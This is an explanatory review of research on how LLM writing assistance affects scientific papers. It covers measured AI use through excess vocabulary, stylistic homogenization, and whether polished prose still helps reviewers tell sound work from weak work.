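# Does AI writing assistance make scientific prose more alike and flawed research harder to detect?

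## How researchers use AI to write, and how that use is measured

Since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a growing number of scientists have written their papers with help from large language models (LLMs). These are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can write, edit and judge prose. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) describes how writing help progressed from dictionary lookups to machine translation, which became fairly fluent around 2016, and then to LLMs that can paraphrase whole sections. LLMs appeal to scientists because most international journals publish in English, many scientists grew up speaking another language, and an LLM can correct a manuscript in seconds for almost nothing.

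The concern about widespread AI writing assistance depends on several steps, each of which could fail separately. LLMs favour certain words and sentence structures, so texts by different authors become more alike, which researchers call stylistic convergence or homogenization. Readers have long treated careful prose as a quality signal, a visible feature from which they guess at something they cannot see, such as how carefully the author ran the experiment. If an LLM can supply careful prose for any manuscript, that guess becomes less reliable. Reviewers, human or AI, who keep guessing this way will then pass weak or fabricated work more often. But convergence might not harm review if reviewers never relied much on prose. Or good writing might lose its value as a signal while reviewers, knowing this, examine the data more closely.

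### Polishing, drafting and full generation

"Using AI to write" covers different activities. In AI polishing, a person writes the text and an LLM improves the wording. In AI drafting, an LLM writes the text from the author's notes, results or instructions. In full generation, an AI system produces the whole paper and sometimes the analysis it reports.

Polishing prose was the most common use of AI in the surveys collected in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026). Of 816 researchers surveyed between November 2023 and April 2024, 50% used LLMs to fix grammar or rephrase text and 21% to draft paragraphs from ideas. Of 5,229 researchers surveyed in the spring of 2024, 28% had edited a paper with AI and 8% had used it for a first draft. Researchers gave those answers before AI agents could work alone for hours. Contaldi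 (2026), a physicist, directed such an agent as it gathered the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft of his paper on the growth of preprints.

How much an LLM changes a text when polishing it depends on the request. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had an LLM rewrite sentences from papers under five kinds of request: correct the grammar, improve the flow, match a conference's style, sound convincing to reviewers, or sound cautious. One sentence reported that 46.6% of participants were primary school graduates. When asked to correct its grammar, the LLM changed little beyond a hyphen. When asked to sound cautious, it wrote "approximately 46.6%", although the figure came from an exact count. Four researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged that 81.8% kept the original meaning, but only 74.5% of those written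 to convince reviewers did. The checkers often disagreed about which sentences had changed, so these figures are rough, but polishing clearly does sometimes alter meaning.

Studies that group polished papers with fully generated ones can mislead badly. Polishing changes the wording of a paper about research that somebody did, while full generation can produce a paper with no research behind it. Suppose 100 papers show signs of AI help. Authors polished 90 of them, and 5 of those have a serious flaw; an AI system generated the other 10, and 6 of those do. The pooled rate of serious flaws is 11%, but the rate is about 6% for the polished papers and 60% for the generated ones. Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, counted a publication as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained even one word from a filtered list of words that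 LLMs favour. A chemist who used AI to smooth one clumsy sentence could end up in the same group as a fraudster who generated everything. Andrew Gray of University College London says in a Chinese news report, 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, that current tools cannot tell generated text from text with corrected grammar, so journals struggle to use them to screen out poor AI-written papers.

### From preprint to publication

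Authors in many fields first post a manuscript as a preprint on a public server such as arXiv, before peer review. They then submit it to a journal, where an editor may reject it immediately, a step called desk rejection. Otherwise, outside reviewers, usually two or three researchers in the same field, write reports and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. The authors revise and reply, sometimes through several rounds. Large computer science conferences follow the same steps on a fixed schedule and ask reviewers for numerical scores. Journals can be slow: *Nature Human Behaviour* received one of the main studies of LLM use in papers in May 2024 and accepted it in June 2025. Published papers therefore reflect the writing habits of a year or more earlier. Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript and seldom rerun the analysis, so the manuscript's prose could influence their judgment.

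The preprint server arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, and from October it limited each submitter to two new papers a month, citing thin, fragmented and machine-written work. Contaldi's counts suggest that the recent jump in submissions is linked to AI tools that can also do research steps, rather than tools that tidy sentences. Outside computer science, submissions grew about 8% a year from 2022 to 2025, their usual pace, while scientists took up chat assistants. From December 2025, just after the release of models built for long autonomous work, they ran 17% above trend. Mathematics papers without a computer science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. The timing alone cannot establish the cause. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026), an editor at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, describes much of that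 journal's own influx as superficially plausible but scientifically flawed articles that people can now produce very quickly, though this is one editor's impression.

### Estimating a share from excess words

Authors' disclosures are nearly useless for measuring AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI, nearly all of which required authors to disclose its use. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published from 2023 onward and found that 76 disclosed AI help with writing. Researchers therefore estimate AI use from the wording of papers.

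The most common method of measuring LLM use is adapted from the study of excess deaths in an epidemic. Researchers use earlier years to estimate how often a word should appear, then compare that with how often it does. If a word is expected in 0.5% of abstracts but appears in 3%, the excess is 2.5 percentage points. If LLMs caused that increase, they were used on at least 2.5% of abstracts. This is a lower bound because an LLM can edit an abstract without adding the word, or edit one that would have contained it anyway.

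Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied this to 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and indexed in PubMed, the main biomedical database. They projected each word's 2024 frequency from its 2021 and 2022 values. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, while "potential", a much more common word, exceeded its expected frequency by 5.2 percentage points. The pandemic had also made some words more frequent, but nearly all of those were content words like "remdesivir", whereas the 2024 surge consisted almost entirely of style words, two-thirds of them verbs. To raise the lower bound, the team counted abstracts containing at least one word from a group. The share of abstracts was 13.6 percentage points above expectation for a group of 291 rare words and 13.4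 points above for a separate group of ten common ones. They concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

That number is now history, partly because use has grown and partly because the arithmetic left a good deal out. Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study, start from a simple mixture:

q = (1 − β) × h + β × m

Here q is the observed share of papers containing the word, h the share expected without LLMs, m the share among papers with LLM help, and β the share of papers that had such help. Solving for β gives (q − h) / (m − h). Nobody can observe m, but it cannot exceed 1, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible answer:

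β ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The 17-point gap is a lower bound on the share of LLM-edited papers, but it misses edited papers that would have used "these" anyway. Dividing by 0.67, the expected share of abstracts without the word, corrects for this and raises the bound to 25%. With a large enough group of words, almost every LLM-edited paper contains at least one, and the bound approaches the true share. If the group is too large, nearly every human-written paper contains one too, and the estimate becomes unstable. The team therefore chose the group that gave the highest bound within a limit on statistical error, and treated the result as an estimate.

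An analysis of 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 estimated LLM use at 19% for 2023, 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025 alone. For 2024 abstracts, the same method gives 31%, more than double the earlier lower bound for that year. The 89% counts papers with a trace of an LLM anywhere from the Introduction to the Discussion, and a single edited passage may be enough. In random 255-word samples, used to compare sections of different lengths, the December figure was 68% for Discussions and 32% for Methods. The 2025 estimate was 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom. Some of that gap may be an artefact because, as Kobak and colleagues point out, native speakers may use LLMs just as much and be better at removing the telltale words.

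The weakest part of these estimates is h, the human baseline. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but they knew the baseline in the simulation. For the real data, they had to extend a 2018–2022 trend by three years. That trend may not hold, because people may pick up LLM vocabulary from their reading or start avoiding "delve" because it looks bad. The astronomy preprint that telescoper discusses, which found AI assistance in more than half of recent astronomy papers, includes the caveat that "every estimate in this literature rests on the model chosen for it." Surveys offer some reassurance about the estimates. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, over 70% of respondents reported using LLMs for writing assistance.

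Estimates for other fields vary as much with the method as with the field. Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, scored 7.3 million full texts from four publishers by how densely they used 228 marker words. The affected articles ranged from faintly influenced to mostly or entirely generated. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, compared papers with text they generated with an LLM to estimate the share of sentences that an LLM had altered beyond spelling and grammar. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) covers engineering and follows the 2025 PubMed method, while *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) covers abstracts written in Korean and follows the newer one.

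| Literature | Period | Estimate | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | at least 13.5% | abstracts, lower bound | Kobak and colleagues |
| Biomedical full papers | 2025 | 77% | papers with any LLM trace | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Four large publishers, many fields | 2025 | 57% | articles | Siler |
| Civil and environmental engineering | 2025 | 26.9% | abstracts, by word gap | *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* |
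| Korean-language abstracts | 2026 | 72.1% | abstracts | *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* |
| Computer science preprints | Sept 2024 | 22.5% | sentences in abstracts | Liang and colleagues |
| Mathematics preprints | Sept 2024 | 7.7% | sentences in abstracts | Liang and colleagues |

The Korean study also offers a hint that many authors use LLMs for more than polishing. In its control experiment, LLMs processed abstracts in different ways, and light polishing alone could not produce the vocabulary now found in the journals. This evidence is weak because the test used one prompt and one model.

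### Scores for single documents

Excess words can indicate LLM use across a body of papers, but they cannot show whether an LLM helped write a particular one. To assess a single document, people use AI-text detectors, software usually trained on examples of human and LLM writing. A detector estimates how likely it is that an LLM wrote the text, or how much of the text an LLM wrote. It bases this estimate on wording, not on a record of how the author worked. Liang and colleagues note particular concern about whether detectors are fair to people who are not native English speakers.

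Labelling single papers by marker words has the same problem. Filimonovic and colleagues kept only words whose frequency had at least quadrupled between 2021 and 2024. Even with this strict filter, up to a quarter of the 2024 papers containing any one of those words would have contained it anyway at the 2021 rate.

### The Flesch score

Marker words suggest that an LLM touched a text. To describe how the prose itself has changed, many researchers use a much older measure, the Flesch Reading Ease score:

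206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier text. Prose with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34. At 25 words and 2.0 syllables it scores about 12. Longer words account for 17 points of that drop and longer sentences for 5. An LLM that swaps "use" for "utilization" therefore lowers the score far more than one that adds a clause. Some studies reverse the sign and call the result writing complexity, so that harder text scores higher.

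The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables. Replacing a semicolon with a full stop, so that a 30-word sentence becomes two of 15 words, raises its score by 15 points without changing its meaning. Few people outside algebraic geometry could explain "The sheaf is flat", but it scores about 118, easier than almost any newspaper. The score does not change if the words within each sentence are shuffled, or if "the treatment worked" becomes "the treatment failed".

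## Whether scientific prose is becoming more alike

The average Flesch score can change a great deal without texts becoming more alike. If every author's sentences grew by five words, the average score would fall, but the differences between authors would stay the same. Researchers need other measures to detect convergence, which is a narrowing of those differences.

### How to measure convergence

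The simplest measures gauge how varied the words within one text are. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog and the dog ran" has nine words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.67. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers repeat words, so researchers often use versions that correct for length. One is the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD), which estimates how many words a text runs on average before its type-token ratio falls to a set threshold.

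Average word variety alone cannot show whether texts are becoming more alike. Suppose three abstracts have word-variety ratios of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and an LLM polishes them until all three have a ratio of 0.6. The average has risen even though the abstracts have become more alike on this measure. To detect such convergence, researchers must also compute the variance, which measures how widely the texts spread around their average.

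Other researchers compare whole texts with each other. A language model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar wording and content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by multiplying them together and dividing by their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two text vectors usually lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when they point the same way. Take three abstracts with the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Each has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products: 0.8 for the first pair, 0 for the first and last, and 0.6 for the remaining pair. The average is 0.47. Suppose that LLM polishing moves the vectors to (0.96, 0.28), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The three cosines become 0.94, 0.80 and 0.96, and the average rises to 0.90. Real vectors contain many more numbers; those that Filimonovic and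 colleagues used have 768. The main weakness of the method is that vectors reflect topic as well as style. If three chemists took up the same question, their vectors would also move closer together, even if their writing styles stayed the same.

A third approach tests whether a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, can still distinguish groups of authors by their writing. If abstracts by Japanese and French authors become indistinguishable, the classifier's accuracy in predicting native language will fall towards chance. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines the share of the classifier's predictions that were right with the share of true cases it found. If it labels 10 abstracts as being by Japanese authors, 8 of them correctly, and the set contains 16 such abstracts, the shares are 0.8 and 0.5, and the F1 score is 0.62. But a classifier trained on old texts may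 also do badly on new ones simply because their wording is unfamiliar.

### What happens when an LLM rewrites a text

A rewriting experiment keeps the author and subject the same, so any change in style must come from the LLM. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 computer science abstracts from arXiv and 1,000 stories from Reddit, all from before ChatGPT. They scored each text by averaging five features, four about word variety and one about the distance between grammatically linked words, and compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

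In the main results, which cover two prompts for each model, LLM rewriting reduced the variance among arXiv abstracts by 18% to 29% in five of the six combinations of model and prompt. In the sixth, where Llama 3 was asked to improve the syntax and grammar, the variance rose by 23%. The largest fall for the Reddit stories was 50%. LLM rewriting therefore usually narrows the range of styles. The exception matters because many scientists ask for grammar correction, although that prompt also invited any other necessary revisions.

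The same team tested whether rewriting hides an author's traits, such as gender and age. They needed texts by people whose traits they knew, so they used student essays, Facebook posts, responses to news stories and speeches in the US Congress, not scientific papers. They trained classifiers to predict the traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. F1 scores fell by about six percentage points on average. The score fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for gender, where random guessing would give 0.50, and from 0.35 to 0.26 for age group, barely above the 0.24 of random guessing. Rewriting also biased the classifiers toward guessing that an author was older, male or a Democrat.

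Six points is a modest loss, and some of it may come from testing the classifiers on unfamiliar wording. The team also checked individual links between words and traits, and many of the links that rewriting seemed to erase were already weak. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, but that was enough to make it statistically insignificant.

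Utami and Sasano ran a similar test on scientific prose and found much bigger losses. They trained two classifiers to guess an author's native language from a paper's title and abstract, with eight options that included British and American English separately. Three LLMs then rewrote the abstracts, using prompts that ranged from light proofreading to fully improving fluency. F1 scores fell by 15 to 35 points, depending on the LLM, the classifier and the age of the papers. One likely reason for the larger effect is that a native language leaves traces in grammar and phrasing, which polishing corrects. Utami and Sasano treat these figures as an upper bound, because real authors edit selectively and some do not use LLMs at all.

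How people use the LLM makes a large difference. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to an LLM. Of these, 28 wrote most of the text themselves, including 12 who refused to have the LLM write any of it. When the team plotted the essays as vectors, these 28 essays spread out about as widely as those from people without access. The essays of the other 27, the heavy users, formed a tight cluster away from the human ones. Heavy users also took a neutral position about 69% more often than the control group did. However, participants chose how heavily to rely on the LLM. People with no strong view about money may be more likely both to hand over the essay and to end up neutral, so random assignment does not settle what caused that difference.

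To study editing separately, the team used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and revised after receiving comments from an expert. The team gave the same first drafts and comments to three LLMs, then measured how much each student's and each LLM's revision changed the mix of words. The measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's revisions, which changed the meaning least among the LLMs, averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7.

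Asking the LLMs for smaller changes did not solve the problem. When told to make minimal edits, they still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When told to correct only the grammar, they still shifted the essays' meaning, as measured by the vectors, more than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. An LLM told to fix the grammar wrote that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

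The expert's comments in that test covered content as well as wording, so they could have prompted an LLM asked only to correct the grammar to change the argument too. Still, when the team left the comments out, the LLMs changed the emotional tone of the essays even more.

These results seem to conflict with others. Wu and colleagues found that a grammar request changed little in a sentence from a paper. In 87% of cases, Sourati and colleagues measured a cosine similarity above 0.95 between the rewritten text and the original, and concluded that the meaning survived. The type of text probably explains part of the difference, since an opinion essay leaves an editor more room for changes than a sentence that reports a percentage. A high cosine similarity is also weaker evidence of preserved meaning than it seems, because scores can bunch near the top of the scale. In the study by Filimonovic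 and colleagues, which used a different language model, the average paper scored 0.82 against separate American papers from the same field and year. Two versions of an abstract can be very similar by this measure and still differ in a single word that determines the conclusion.

### What has happened in published papers

Real papers come from authors who used LLMs heavily, lightly or not at all, so any convergence should be weaker than in the experiments. It is also harder to attribute to LLMs, because scientific prose was already changing before they came into use.

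Sourati and colleagues studied 80,238 arXiv abstracts in computational linguistics and computer vision from January 2018 to November 2024. They had no comparison group of authors without access to LLMs, so they compared the months after ChatGPT's release with the earlier trend. The variance in style was already shrinking before the release in November 2022. Afterwards it shrank nearly three times as fast, though there was no sudden drop at the release itself. The share of abstracts that a detector labelled as AI-written also modestly helped to predict the variance five months later (p = 0.036). The Reddit stories had no clear downward trend before ChatGPT, so the earlier decline was not common to all writing.

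Utami and Sasano found that the change began even earlier. They applied their classifiers to papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, in three periods: up to 2015, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 to 2025. One classifier identified the writer's native language in 73% of the earliest papers, 65% of the middle group and 63% of the latest. The other's accuracy fell from 72% to 63% to 59%. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and Utami and Sasano link it to the improvement in machine translation around 2016.

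The study had only 50 papers per language in each period, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of LLMs. The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. Between the last two periods, one classifier's F1 score fell from 0.44 to 0.24 for British authors and from 0.62 to 0.51 for Japanese authors, but rose from 0.74 to 0.89 for Chinese authors. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may rely on Chinese models that normalize English differently, but they have no evidence about which tools those authors used.

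In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. They also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from the 2022 papers, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used. In the later papers, "utilize" became more common and "use" less common, and "comprehensive" rose while "good" fell. The general-purpose words that changed most between the two periods largely matched those that GPT-3.5 added or removed, but the technical terms did not. LLMs are therefore a good explanation for the change in style, which happened alongside a separate change in topics. "Utilize" once tended to mean using something to its full potential, but it increasingly means just "use".

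Miletić and Falk found that the human passages had the more varied vocabulary by one measure, but the LLM versions did by another. Style also changed much less between earlier and later papers than it did when an LLM rewrote a passage. The style features they chose explained 29% of the variation between original and rewritten passages, but only 5.6% of the variation between earlier and later papers. Because they compared only two periods, they cannot tell whether the drift began before ChatGPT.

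In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They analysed 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers, and concluded that its prose had not become more uniform. They ranked the change between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 against 37 earlier changes of the same length. Word variety rose by 18.9%, the largest increase on record, and sentence lengths varied as much as before.

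But average variety can rise while papers become more alike, as in the example of the three abstracts. In Sourati and colleagues' arXiv data, the average of their five features rose while the variance shrank. The CHI study tested convergence most directly by counting four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. These made up 0.37% to 0.41% of four-word phrases between 2009 and 2020, 0.42% to 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and 0.39% in 2026. The small rise began three years before CHI 2024, the first conference whose authors could have used ChatGPT. The measure is also easily distorted. An earlier version of the analysis showed a false decline because the publisher's standard permission notice had stayed in some of the papers.

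Kosch and colleagues date the start of the change in word choice to 2021 or 2022, and describe LLMs as having accelerated a change that was already under way. Their own yearly figures suggest that most of the change came later:

| Median CHI paper | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 32.3 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Average word length (letters) | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Word variety (MTLD, first 1,500 words) | 93.6 | 91.8 | 128.9 |
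| Words per sentence | 22.8 | 22.9 | 21.6 |
| First-person words per 10,000 | 169 | 176 | 142 |

Reading ease fell 4 points between 2020 and 2023 and almost 10 points over the next three years. Word variety did not rise until after 2023. Some change came before ChatGPT, but it is hard to interpret because CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021. The team treats the 2026 figures as provisional, because a change in how the publisher produces papers might explain part of the jump.

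Two larger comparisons are consistent with these findings. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) covers 1.8 million articles and compares their abstracts with a projection of the earlier trend. Word variety was 4.3% above the projection, emphatic words were 20.1% above it, and words that express caution were 13.0% below it. At CHI, emphatic words also became more common, but cautious words did not become rarer. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for preprints in AI, quantitative biology, statistics and medicine. In all four fields, phrases became less deeply nested within sentences, and the depth of nesting varied less.

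None of these studies had a comparison group of scientists without access to LLMs, so they can't show how much of the change would have happened anyway. The best evidence that LLMs contributed is that the changes in real papers resemble those in the rewriting experiments and, in several cases, sped up after 2022.

### Words that authors have learned to avoid

Marker words like "delve" became famous in early 2024, and authors may now remove them. Kosch and colleagues cite Geng and Trotta, who found that several of these words dropped sharply once people knew that LLMs favoured them, while less conspicuous words such as "significant" kept rising. The pattern is similar in the CHI papers. "Delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Of 17 published marker words, 11 had more than doubled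 by 2024, but only 6 were still at double their old level in 2026.

Authors may be deleting words like "delve", and newer LLMs may also use it less. The CHI data cannot separate these explanations. Counting "delve" would suggest that LLM influence had disappeared by 2026, the year in which reading ease at CHI fell fastest. Word counts can also overstate LLM use. Kosch and colleagues cite a study by Yakura and colleagues that found the same vocabulary spreading in academic podcasts, so some authors now use these words without help from an LLM.

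Measures based on ordinary words are harder to evade, because an author who removes "delve" is unlikely to check how often "of" appears. Kosch and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the 2021–2023 papers from the 2024–2026 papers using only 157 function words, such as "of", "the" and "while", which reveal almost nothing about the topic. Given one paper from each period, it would pick out the later one about 86% of the time, compared with 58% for a comparable split at 2014. "Of" and "a" became rarer, while "across" and "beyond" became more common. The drop in "of" is a sign of compression, in which "adaptation of the user interface" becomes "user interface adaptation".

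Authors do not always avoid even the famous signs of AI writing. Dashes between words, perhaps the best-known supposed sign, rose by 72% at CHI between 2025 and 2026. The team checked that a change in how the files encode dashes could not explain this. The share of repeated four-word phrases went back to normal in 2026, perhaps because authors removed phrases they recognized as typical of LLMs, or perhaps because the phrases really became less common. One year of data is not enough to tell.

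### Losing a handicap or losing a voice

Convergence in prose need not be bad. Reviewers may judge scientists who write in a second language by their English, and moving towards standard academic English might remove that disadvantage, which has nothing to do with their research.

Filimonovic and colleagues measured how similar 5.65 million articles, each with at least one author at an institution in a non-English-speaking country, were to American articles from the same field and year. Compared with other articles in the same journal and year, those containing an AI marker word became more similar to the American articles, by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024, relative to 2022. The study found no such change between 2021 and 2022, although two years is a short period for testing the earlier trend.

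The effect is small, roughly a tenth of the normal variation between papers, and it depends on how the team identified AI use. When they required two marker words instead of one, the convergence was smaller and did not appear until 2024. The convergence remained when they removed AI-marked papers from the American comparison set, and when they compared everything with American papers from 2021, before LLMs could have changed them.

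Convergence was stronger among the authors who would gain the most from an LLM's help with English, which supports the idea that LLMs remove a handicap. It was stronger for teams from a single country than for international ones, and among single-country teams it was stronger where the national language is very different from English. It was also stronger in lower-impact journals, whose authors are less likely to have had professional editing.

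But some evidence does not fit the explanation that authors are catching up with native speakers. British authors already write in their native language, yet Utami and Sasano's classifiers increasingly misclassified them as American. The use of "a" and "the" is stronger evidence. European authors once used these words more often than East Asian authors, whose languages mostly lack them, but in recent papers European use has dropped towards the East Asian level. If LLMs were only correcting mistakes, one would expect East Asian use to have risen. Utami and Sasano interpret this as movement towards a style that LLMs tend to produce, which is not quite the style of native speakers.

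Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that standardization can suppress minority voices and narrow the ways people reason, but concede that a standard language can reduce bias against people who write in nonstandard dialects. That concession matters more for scientific papers than for diaries or political speeches, because a reader of a chemistry paper loses very little if the prose no longer shows the author's age or personality. Readers lose more when polishing removes a scientist's caution about a result, because that caution is part of the claim.

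### Similar wording and similar ideas

Papers can use the same phrases to describe unrelated discoveries, so evidence about wording cannot by itself establish that scientific ideas are becoming less varied. Some studies look at content more directly.

*More of the same?* (2026) reports that passages in papers have become more similar in meaning over the years to passages from earlier papers on the same topics. The increase is not just a result of more papers crowding the vector space. But passages can resemble each other because they describe the same standard method or summarize the same background, so this is only indirect evidence about originality.

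*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) links similarity between abstracts to LLM use more directly. It splits computer science abstracts on arXiv into two halves by how closely each resembles its nearest neighbour. By September 2024, LLMs had altered an estimated 23.0% of sentences in the half with closer neighbours and 18.7% in the other half. LLMs might have made those abstracts more similar, or researchers in crowded areas, whose papers would resemble each other anyway, might use LLMs more. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

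The best-known evidence of narrowing ideas concerns AI in research generally. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied the natural sciences through successive waves of machine learning, deep learning and LLMs. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations, but AI adoption was associated with a smaller collective range of topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues caution that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Their method also misses uses of AI that a paper does not mention, so a biologist who polished a paper with an LLM without saying so would count as someone who did not use AI. The study therefore provides little evidence about polishing. It is mostly about AI as a research tool, which may draw scientists towards questions where plenty of data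 already exists.

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found that scientists who adopted LLMs cited more varied sources. Both findings could be true, since researchers might each read more widely with an LLM's help and still all work on the same fashionable problem. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) argues that AI may make it easier to search for ideas close to what is already known but discourage more distant searches, so theory alone cannot predict the net effect on creativity.

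In the rewriting experiments with abstracts, each paper's research question was fixed before the LLM saw it, and the style usually became more uniform anyway. Prose can therefore become more uniform without any change in what scientists study. To learn whether polishing itself narrows ideas, a researcher would need to compare the topics of scientists who use LLMs only for polishing with those of similar scientists who don't use them.

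## What good writing told reviewers before AI, and what it tells them now

LLMs have made scientific prose somewhat more alike. Reviewers mainly need to know whether prose still helps them tell sound research from weak research. There are good reasons to think it once did, which economists worked out while studying a quite different setting.

### Why careful prose carried information

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who cannot see how productive a job applicant will be. They can infer it from a degree, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, as long as productive people find the degree easier to earn. If the higher pay for graduates justifies the effort for productive people but not for others, only productive people will get the degree.

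Prose can work the same way. Suppose that journals accept only careful prose and that a scientist will spend up to 10 days on the writing to get a paper accepted. A scientist with clear results can describe them well in 4 days. A scientist with muddled results needs 12 days to make them sound coherent, so only the first scientist polishes the paper. If an LLM cuts these times to 1 and 2 days, polishing becomes worthwhile for both, and reviewers can no longer tell them apart by their prose. The same happens if the LLM saves only a quarter of the time. The scientist with muddled results then needs 9 days, still three times as long as the other's 3, but short enough to make polishing worthwhile.

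In two formal models, making papers easier to produce can weaken peer review even if reviewers and editors are as careful as before. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) shows that a harmless review process can become harmful when presentation takes less effort, even though reviewers behave exactly as they did before. In *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), researchers know the quality of their own work and choose how ambitious a paper to write, and an editor uses that ambition to decide how closely to review it. When papers take less effort to produce, weaker researchers can more easily imitate stronger ones, even though the editor already follows the best available rule.

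Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, apply the idea beyond economics. They use "mental proof" for a visible action that certifies something others can't see about a person's mind, such as what the person knows. A clear explanation of a difficult experiment used to be fairly good proof that its author understood the experiment, but it is weaker proof if an LLM could have written it.

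In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers should now mostly disregard prose, and that confusing good writing with good work was "harmless while writing well was expensive". But that confusion already put scientists who write in a second language at a disadvantage.

It is hard to say how much AI has reduced the effort of writing a scientific paper. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which access to ChatGPT cut the time people spent on professional writing tasks by 40% and raised the rated quality of their work by 18%. Those tasks were much shorter and simpler than a research paper, but today's LLMs are also far better than the one tested.

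### How the information fades

Bayes' rule gives the probability of something hidden after one has seen a piece of evidence. Suppose that 30% of submissions are sound, and that polished prose appears in 80% of sound papers and 30% of weak ones. These numbers are made up for illustration. The probability that a polished paper is sound is:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.24 / 0.45 = 53%

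Of 100 submissions, 45 are polished, and 24 of those are sound. Polish therefore raises a reviewer's estimate of the chance that a paper is sound from 30% to 53%, which is useful but far from conclusive. The table repeats the calculation for two ways in which AI might change the shares.

| Case | Sound papers with polish | Weak papers with polish | Chance a polished paper is sound | Chance a rough paper is sound |
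|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 30% | 53% | 11% |
| Nearly everyone polishes | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Authors of weak papers polish more | 80% | 95% | 27% | 63% |

If nearly everyone polishes their prose, the probability that a polished paper is sound is 31%, so reviewers learn almost nothing from polish. If weak papers are polished more often than sound ones, the probability drops to 27%, below the starting rate. Polish then counts against a paper, and rough prose counts in its favor. The effect depends on the ratio of the share of sound papers that are polished to the share of weak papers that are. Polish raises the probability that a paper is sound when this ratio is above 1, as with 80 to 30, and lowers it when the ratio is below 1.

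Reviewers who don't notice the change will do worse than before. If they pass every polished paper, they let through 63 weak papers out of 100 submissions instead of 21. They also reject fewer sound papers for rough prose, 1.5 instead of 6. The change that lets weak papers through therefore also helps researchers with sound work, many of them probably writing in a second language.

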